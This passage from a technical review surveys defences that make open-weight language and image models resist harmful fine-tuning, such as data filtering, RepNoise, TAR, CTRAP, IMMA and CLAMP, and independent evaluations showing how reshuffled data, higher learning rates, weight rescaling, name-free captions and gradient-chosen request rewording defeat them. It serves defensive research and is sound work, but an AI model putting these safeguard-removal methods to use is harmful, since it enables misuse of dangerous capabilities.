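Filtering pre-training data is the extreme form of removing harmful features. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology and then trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues' simplest filter removes every pre-training document that contains at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A more selective version passes those documents to a small classifier and keeps the ones classified as harmless. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

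The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what the post-training defences in the comparison withstood. The main post-training defence was circuit breaking, a representation-level method that makes the activations for hazardous text at six layers orthogonal to the original ones. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

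Circuit breaking hides features that a network has already learned, and further training can reverse that change. A model trained on filtered data never learned those features, so an attacker has to teach it the subject.

That is slower but not necessarily expensive, since the 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, a small expense for a professional team. The models were also fairly weak, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once the unfiltered one answered about half of the biology questions correctly. A stronger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from its training on related subjects.

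Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered questions about a research abstract well when the prompt included it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning when the model was also given such documents in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the documents could also read them without the model, so the model's extra help may be limited.

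Another experiment added false information about dangerous biology to the training data, to do more than leave the models ignorant. This didn't improve on filtering and often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because even false biology taught them to guess better.

### What speaks for each choice

A developer who has not started pre-training and is worried about a well-defined body of knowledge should filter it out of the training data. Filtering has withstood longer fine-tuning than any other method covered here, and it leaves unrelated abilities intact. However, legitimate users lose the knowledge too, and the developer must identify the danger before training. Filtering is much less suited to preventing behaviour such as writing abusive messages, which a model can do with ordinary language skills.

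Filtering the training data of a finished model would mean training it again from scratch, so the choice is between the two levels. RepNoise does little damage to permitted uses and requires no simulated attack, but it makes most sense when the developer's harmful examples closely match what attackers will use, which is rarely certain. For hazardous knowledge, TAR has better evidence because it has been tested against a wider range of attacks. It suits a developer who is willing to give up about ten points of general accuracy for that protection.

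Refusals are the hardest thing to protect at either level. TAR lowered the success of harmful requests by less than nine points, and RepNoise had no visible benefit in the same comparison. A developer whose model has dangerous knowledge should therefore try to remove that knowledge rather than rely on more durable refusals.

CTRAP and Gradient Immunity suit a company that keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning, because it can keep a protective component in place and a customer whose model collapses has to submit another job. SEAM and AntiDote make fewer assumptions about who controls training, but their protection also depends on the attack resembling the attacks the defender prepared for.

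RepNoise's freezing experiment is a reason to let the defence change the earliest layers, whichever objective a developer picks. The experiment is also easy to repeat as a test of other defences. If a defence works just as well when only the last few layers can change, the features in the earlier layers are intact, and an attacker who fine-tunes for longer will probably be able to use them.

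## Testing protection against fine-tuning the defender did not simulate

After release, the attacker chooses the training data, software and duration, and can rewrite the weights before training starts. Tests in a paper proposing a defence can cover only a few combinations of these choices, and the defence's designers usually pick them. Three independent evaluations from 2025 and 2026 changed choices that the original tests had held fixed, and in most cases much of the protection disappeared.

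### Repeating the published attacks on RepNoise and TAR

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-tested two defences for language models, starting from the weights, code and data their designers had released.

They first repeated the attack from RepNoise's own paper, changing only the order of the training examples. The original code always used the same order, so every repetition gave the same result. Results varied widely across five random orders. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was about as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-chat after the same attack. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, but an attacker can run the attack five times and keep the most harmful model.

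Changing the training software had an even larger effect. RepNoise gave no visible protection when a widely used library replaced the original attack code. One reason may be that the original code also trained the model to predict the meaningless padding at the end of short examples, which could have weakened the attack. Qi and colleagues also noticed that about 75% of the test questions appeared in the data used to build and attack the defence. When they repeated the attack with separate data, the defended model again became about as harmful as the undefended one.

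A later evaluation of TAR used biosecurity questions, on which undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores about 71% and guessing scores 25%. The TAR paper had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. When the later evaluation repeated each attack with five random orders of the fine-tuning data, the best run of each exceeded 60% accuracy. Attacking with a different learning-rate schedule succeeded consistently.

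The schedule matters because of how TAR seems to work. Qi and colleagues found extremely large gradients in the first few steps of an attack on the TAR model, followed by a jump in the loss. They suspect that these large first updates damage the model. If so, the attack fails because training breaks down, and the protection disappears once training is stable from the start. This is much weaker protection than a lasting obstacle to learning, and an average over many badly configured attacks would not reveal the difference.

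In one test, Qi and colleagues did no fine-tuning and instead presented the same questions in another format. The first released version of TAR scored above 45% instead of about 25%, so it had kept much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

### Harmless training data and side effects

Fine-tuning on harmless data is a good test of whether a defence has removed information, because the data can't put the information back. After fine-tuning on a small set of harmless examples, the RepNoise model answered many harmful questions again. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on general biology text, which the defence was not meant to affect, and the model recovered most of its accuracy on biosecurity questions. General biology might help a little with such questions, but it is unlikely to explain a recovery of that size.

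The result for RepNoise is consistent with the weakness in its noise term. Harmless fine-tuning did not have the same effect on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

Not all harmless data undoes TAR, however. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biosecurity model on economics texts, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, but its accuracy on hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. A developer should therefore try several harmless datasets, including some close to the restricted domain.

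Qi and colleagues also measured TAR's effect on a wider range of abilities. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the second released version before any attack.

| Test | Undefended | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Programming tasks (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

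The first row matches the drop of about ten points in TAR's own paper. That drop was measured on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick a letter, so it badly understates the damage. When the model had to write an answer, it often produced nonsense, even for basic questions such as what microbiology is. In the last row, blocking one kind of dangerous knowledge made the model more willing to answer other harmful requests.

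### What TAR's designers changed

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted several of these findings and responded in the final version of their paper. They traced the problem with question formats to a large amount of hazardous text in the data meant to preserve TAR's ordinary abilities. They removed this text and retrained the model. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the format no longer made a difference, but the retrained model was much worse than the first version at answering harmless biology questions.

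Tamirisa and colleagues also found a bug in the training software that overrode their choice of random seeds, so the test attacks had presented examples in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. After fixing the bug, they saw the same variation between runs at 1,000 steps as Qi and colleagues had. In the first version of their paper, they claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the final version, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps, and most of their tests stop at 500.

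Even within 500 steps, some attacks clearly succeeded, although the published average accuracy on biosecurity questions was 35.2%. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left accuracy at around 30% or lower, but six raised it above 50%, and the strongest raised it to 68%, almost as high as the undefended model's. The average understates the risk because an attacker would use one of those six.

RepNoise's designers gave feedback on the re-evaluation but don't appear to have published a reply. They had conceded in their original paper that higher learning rates and more data could defeat the method, but the re-evaluation shows that it can be defeated without either.

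Qi and colleagues recommend that claims about such defences resemble those for burglar-resistant safes, which are rated by how many minutes they withstand an expert with a given set of tools. A comparable claim for a language model would specify the kinds of fine-tuning and the length of attack, and give the worst result over several runs.

### Continuing the same attack

A defence may hold up in every run of the planned length and still wear off later. *A Few Steps Further* (May 2026) tests this by leaving the attack as it is and continuing it. The paper surveys fifteen defences for language models and sorts them by what their objectives assume about the attacker:

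- Six assume that fine-tuning amounts to a small disturbance of the model's weights or activations, and train the model to keep refusing under such disturbances. AntiDote is in this group.
- RepNoise assumes that the features present at release are the ones the attacker needs.
- Five simulate a short attack. These include MLAC, TAR, Booster and CTRAP.
- SEAM and a related method, SDD, assume that learning harmful behaviour will continue to damage general ability.

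The remaining method, KT-IPA, combines the removal of features with simulated attacks.

The researchers tested six of the fifteen defences. Booster and CTRAP simulate an attack. Vaccine trains the model to refuse while disturbing its activations. VAA disturbs the weights instead and gives more emphasis to the examples that the model handles worst. SAM-unlearning trains the model to unlearn harmful answers so that the unlearning should survive small changes to the weights. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text, so that retraining it to answer them properly should harm its ability to follow instructions.

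All six defences have a loss as their objective, which makes them parameter-level, even though Vaccine disturbs activations. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about defences that remove harmful features.

The researchers applied each defence to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and chose versions that reduced harmfulness without destroying general ability. They then fine-tuned each model for three epochs on harmful examples only, at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs with a defence and 12 without. A judge model scored answers to 1,000 new harmful questions on a scale from 0 to 1 for how useful they were to the harmful request. The researchers measured general ability as the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

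In all 72 runs, harmfulness was higher after fine-tuning than at release. The average increase was 0.372, but individual increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so harmfulness increased very little in some runs. In most runs, it rose during the first epoch, at about the same stage as in the undefended model. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, release → end |
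|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Vaccine's result is the worst for a defender, because the attacked model became both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is supposed to make the model collapse under harmful training, but Zephyr became very harmful while losing only about 7 points of general ability.

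When Qwen3 was defended with VAA, the attack made the model more harmful but reduced its general ability to roughly the level of guessing. An attacker who wants a competent assistant would have little use for it. Measuring harmfulness alone would have made VAA look less effective than it was.

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear case of a defence holding, and it held at every learning rate. However, the defence lowered Zephyr's general ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. Few developers would release a model with that much damage, and its low harmfulness may partly reflect a poor ability to answer questions of any kind.

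VAA's protection did not last on Llama-3.1-8B. After three epochs at the highest learning rate, all six defended versions of that model ended between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model at 0.528. This is also the clearest result for Booster, SDD and SAM-unlearning.

Each run used only one random seed, which matters given how much RepNoise and TAR varied between seeds. All the attacks used the same dataset, so the study varies how often the attacker repeats the examples but not the number of different examples. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove hazardous knowledge, and the researchers had to adapt it to harmful answers. These caveats could change the ranking of the defences, but they are unlikely to explain why all six converged on Llama-3.1.

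### Changing how an image generator is fine-tuned

Li and colleagues' tests on image classifiers showed that a new optimizer or slightly altered images could weaken protection. They also ran a larger set of experiments on Stable Diffusion, using IMMA and CLAMP to immunize the model against the styles of five artists. The standard attack was LoRA fine-tuning on 20 images in an artist's style. They then changed one part of the attack at a time and made the same change to the attack on the undefended model.

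The table gives the SGR, averaged over the five artists.

| What the attacker changed | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Added random noise to the images | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| Took images from a different generator | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Altered pixels using the model's gradients | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| Left the artist's name out of the captions | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| New images, altered pixels and new captions together | 6.2 | 15.5 |
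| Tripled the learning rate | 6.8 | 20.6 |
| Raised the learning rate tenfold | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Rewrote the weights without changing the output | 8.1 | 9.6 |

Raising the learning rate tenfold weakened both defences more than any other change. It hardly affected the undefended model, whose similarity to the artists' styles fell by an average of 0.009, where most values lie between 0.5 and 0.9. Similarity rose by 0.100 in the models immunized with IMMA and by 0.127 in those immunized with CLAMP, so the lower SGR reflects a real gain for the attacker. This weakness is expected for CLAMP, because its bound on the attacker's progress holds only while the learning rate is small enough for the updates to shrink.

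IMMA's protection fell by more than half when the attacker kept the same images but replaced the artist's name with a description of the style. Li and colleagues found that, in the layers that connect text to images, immunization had amplified the protected artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111, compared with 11 to 15 for other artists' names. The defence therefore depended largely on the attacker using the name, which the attack doesn't require.

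The combined change to the data reduced IMMA's SGR for one artist, Kelly McKernan, from 23.57 to −1.53 (standard deviation 1.57), which amounts to no remaining protection. CLAMP kept an SGR of 31.92 for the same artist under the same attack, and 23.76 when the attacker instead raised the learning rate tenfold. These results are exceptions, but Li and colleagues did not test an attack that combined the higher learning rate with the new data.

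MIMA, which extends IMMA to several concepts at once, did worse. Averaged over four groups of artists, its SGR fell from 20.8 to 8.2 with the new captions and to −5.3 with the tenfold learning rate. At that rate, the immunized model imitated every artist in every group better than the unprotected model did, so releasing it would have slightly helped an attacker.

Li and colleagues also tested CLAMP on three small language models. After standard harmful fine-tuning, two moderation models judged between 0.6% and 4.8% of the answers harmful. The researchers then used the immunized model's gradients to choose changes to the wording of the attacker's training requests, which raised this share to between 60% and 82%. With random changes from an equally large search, the share was at least 45 percentage points lower.

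The altered requests also made harmful fine-tuning much more effective on the undefended models. CLAMP's good results against the standard attack had therefore come partly from that attack's weakness, and CLAMP kept little of its relative advantage against the stronger attack.

### Rewriting the weights without changing the output

The last row of the table comes from an unusual attack that changes the released weights before any fine-tuning without changing the model's behaviour. It works because different sets of weights can define the same function.

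An attention layer, the part of the network that lets different positions exchange information, has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Its output depends on them only through the products $W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_V W_O$. Suppose the attacker multiplies $W_Q$ and $W_O$ by a number $c$ and divides $W_K$ and $W_V$ by it. The products stay the same:

$$(cW_Q)\left(\tfrac{1}{c}W_K\right)^\top = W_Q W_K^\top, \qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{c}W_V\right)(cW_O) = W_V W_O$$

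The model therefore generates the same images as before, but it responds differently to fine-tuning. If LoRA adds an update $\Delta$ to the rescaled $W_K$, the result is

$$\tfrac{1}{c}W_K + \Delta = \tfrac{1}{c}\left(W_K + c\,\Delta\right)$$

The update has $c$ times the effect it would have had on the original weights. The same is true of updates to $W_V$, while updates to $W_Q$ and $W_O$ have only $1/c$ times the effect. The attacker has effectively raised the learning rate for half the matrices and lowered it for the other half, which probably explains why the results resemble those for a higher learning rate.

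With $c = 10$, the SGR fell for all five artists under both defences. For Thomas Kinkade, it fell from 18.43 to 4.81 for IMMA and from 30.52 to 7.01 for CLAMP. The same rescaling made the immunized models better at imitating the styles and the undefended model slightly worse, by 0.021 on average.

Part of the protection must therefore have depended on how the weights were written and not on what the model computes. That part is of very little use, because an attacker can remove it by rescaling the weights, which needs no training data, hardly any computation, and no knowledge of which defence the developer used. Rescaling is also a convenient test, because any change in the result must come from how fine-tuning responds to the weights.

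A defence that removes the necessary information from the features should be much less sensitive to this attack. Rescaling does not change the layer's output, so the later layers receive no new information. Li and colleagues did not test this prediction, since both defences in the experiment are parameter-level.

### Defenders who prepare for the change

A defender who knows about these attacks could include them when building the defence. Li and colleagues tried this in two ways, and neither worked.

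They first immunized the image generator with five captions per artist instead of one. When the attacker used captions without the artist's name, IMMA's average SGR was 8.8, compared with 9.1 for the original version. This was a limited attempt, because the five captions varied the wording but all still contained the name. Immunizing with descriptions of the style would be a better test, although it might damage the model's ability to produce similar styles that the developer wants to permit.

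The second attempt matched the attack more closely, because the defender learned that the attacker would triple the learning rate and used the same rate in the simulation. Both defences did worse against this attack with the adaptation than without it. IMMA's average SGR fell from 6.8 to 6.0, and CLAMP's from 20.6 to 14.7. Other settings may have needed to change too, but the result shows that a mismatch in learning rates was not the whole problem.

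Tamirisa and colleagues had more success with TAR. They found that early versions failed against one kind of attack, so they added a short version of that attack to the simulation. Accuracy on biosecurity questions after the full-length attack then fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The average over all 26 attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%, so the addition helped against attacks other than the one it targeted. They also found that when they simulated more steps, a real attack went longer without making progress.

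Adapting a defence can therefore work, at least against attacks of a few hundred steps. But the defender has to adapt it before release, and six of the 26 attacks still got past the improved version. After release, attackers can look for new weaknesses in the published weights, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

### What each design assumes

The failures differ enough that a developer can often tell from the measurements which assumption does not hold. The table also includes the condition-number method, which the tests with retrained classifier heads cover.

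| Design | Assumption | What breaks it | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short simulated attack (TAR, Booster, SOPHON) | The real attack resembles the simulated one | Longer training, or another schedule or optimizer | Results vary between runs, or harmful performance rises after a flat stretch |
| Resistance to small disturbances (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning) | Fine-tuning keeps the model close to its released state | Continuing the same attack | Harmfulness approaches that of the undefended model |
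| Collapse under harmful training (CTRAP, SDD) | Harmful learning always damages general ability | Continuing the same attack | Harmfulness rises while general ability falls only a little |
| Blocking a named concept (IMMA, MIMA) | The attacker uses similar captions and images | Describing the style without the name | The protected style returns, with no similar gain for the undefended model |
| Shrinking updates (CLAMP) | The attacker's steps are small enough | A higher learning rate or rescaled weights | SGR falls steadily as the steps get larger |
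| Noise in the harmful features (RepNoise) | The features no longer contain the information | Reshuffled or harmless training data | Harmful answers return although the training data contains none |
| Badly conditioned features (condition-number method) | The attacker uses plain gradient descent on unaltered inputs | Adam, or altered training images | The gap to the undefended model narrows or disappears |

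The third column lists changes that have worked in published tests, but others may work too. SEAM makes much the same assumption as CTRAP and SDD, but *A Few Steps Further* does not test SEAM. Every such test should also measure the model's general ability, because otherwise a broken model looks protected and an attack that ruins the model looks successful.

### Failures of a level and failures of a method

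Some of these failures are weak evidence against parameter-level defences in general, because a new parameter-level method would not necessarily have any of them. TAR's question-format problem came from contaminated data, and cleaning the data fixed it. IMMA depends on an artist's name because of the captions it trains with. VAA's damage to Zephyr might be avoidable with different settings.

The loss of protection under longer training is more general. It occurred with SOPHON on image classifiers and with six methods with different objectives on language models. All of these methods measure a loss at or near the released weights. None of their objectives constrains the model beyond that region, and an attacker who keeps training will eventually leave it. This looks like a weakness of parameter-level defences as developers currently build them. CLAMP is meant to extend the constraint indefinitely,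 but its guarantee depends on the attacker's learning rate.

Representation-level defences usually fail because they leave the harmful information in the model's representations. RepNoise and circuit breaking both failed under harmless fine-tuning. Such defences fall short of their stated goal, and a better measure of what the features contain might prevent this. Even if a defence met its goal, full fine-tuning could still build new features. There is much less evidence about how much training that would take, because existing methods have rarely removed the features thoroughly enough for an attacker to need new ones.

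None of the three evaluations compares parameter-level and representation-level defences under the same attack. Qi and colleagues tested one of each, but RepNoise protected refusals in a Llama-2 model and TAR restricted knowledge in a Llama-3 model, so the attacks and the measures of harm differed. All six defences in *A Few Steps Further* are parameter-level, as are the three that Li and colleagues applied to image generators. On image classifiers, Li and colleagues tested the condition-number method and CLAMP on the same four tasks, but with different training recipes and limits on how much the attacker could alter the images.

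The direct comparisons for language models come from papers that propose one of the competing defences. Tamirisa and colleagues compared TAR with RMU on the same base model, but RMU was a weak baseline for tests of fine-tuning. For refusals, they compared TAR with RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues had designed to withstand fine-tuning, but the two methods protected different base models. An independent test of RepNoise and TAR on one model, with the same harmful task and repeated runs, would compare parameter-level and representation-level defences better than any of these results do.
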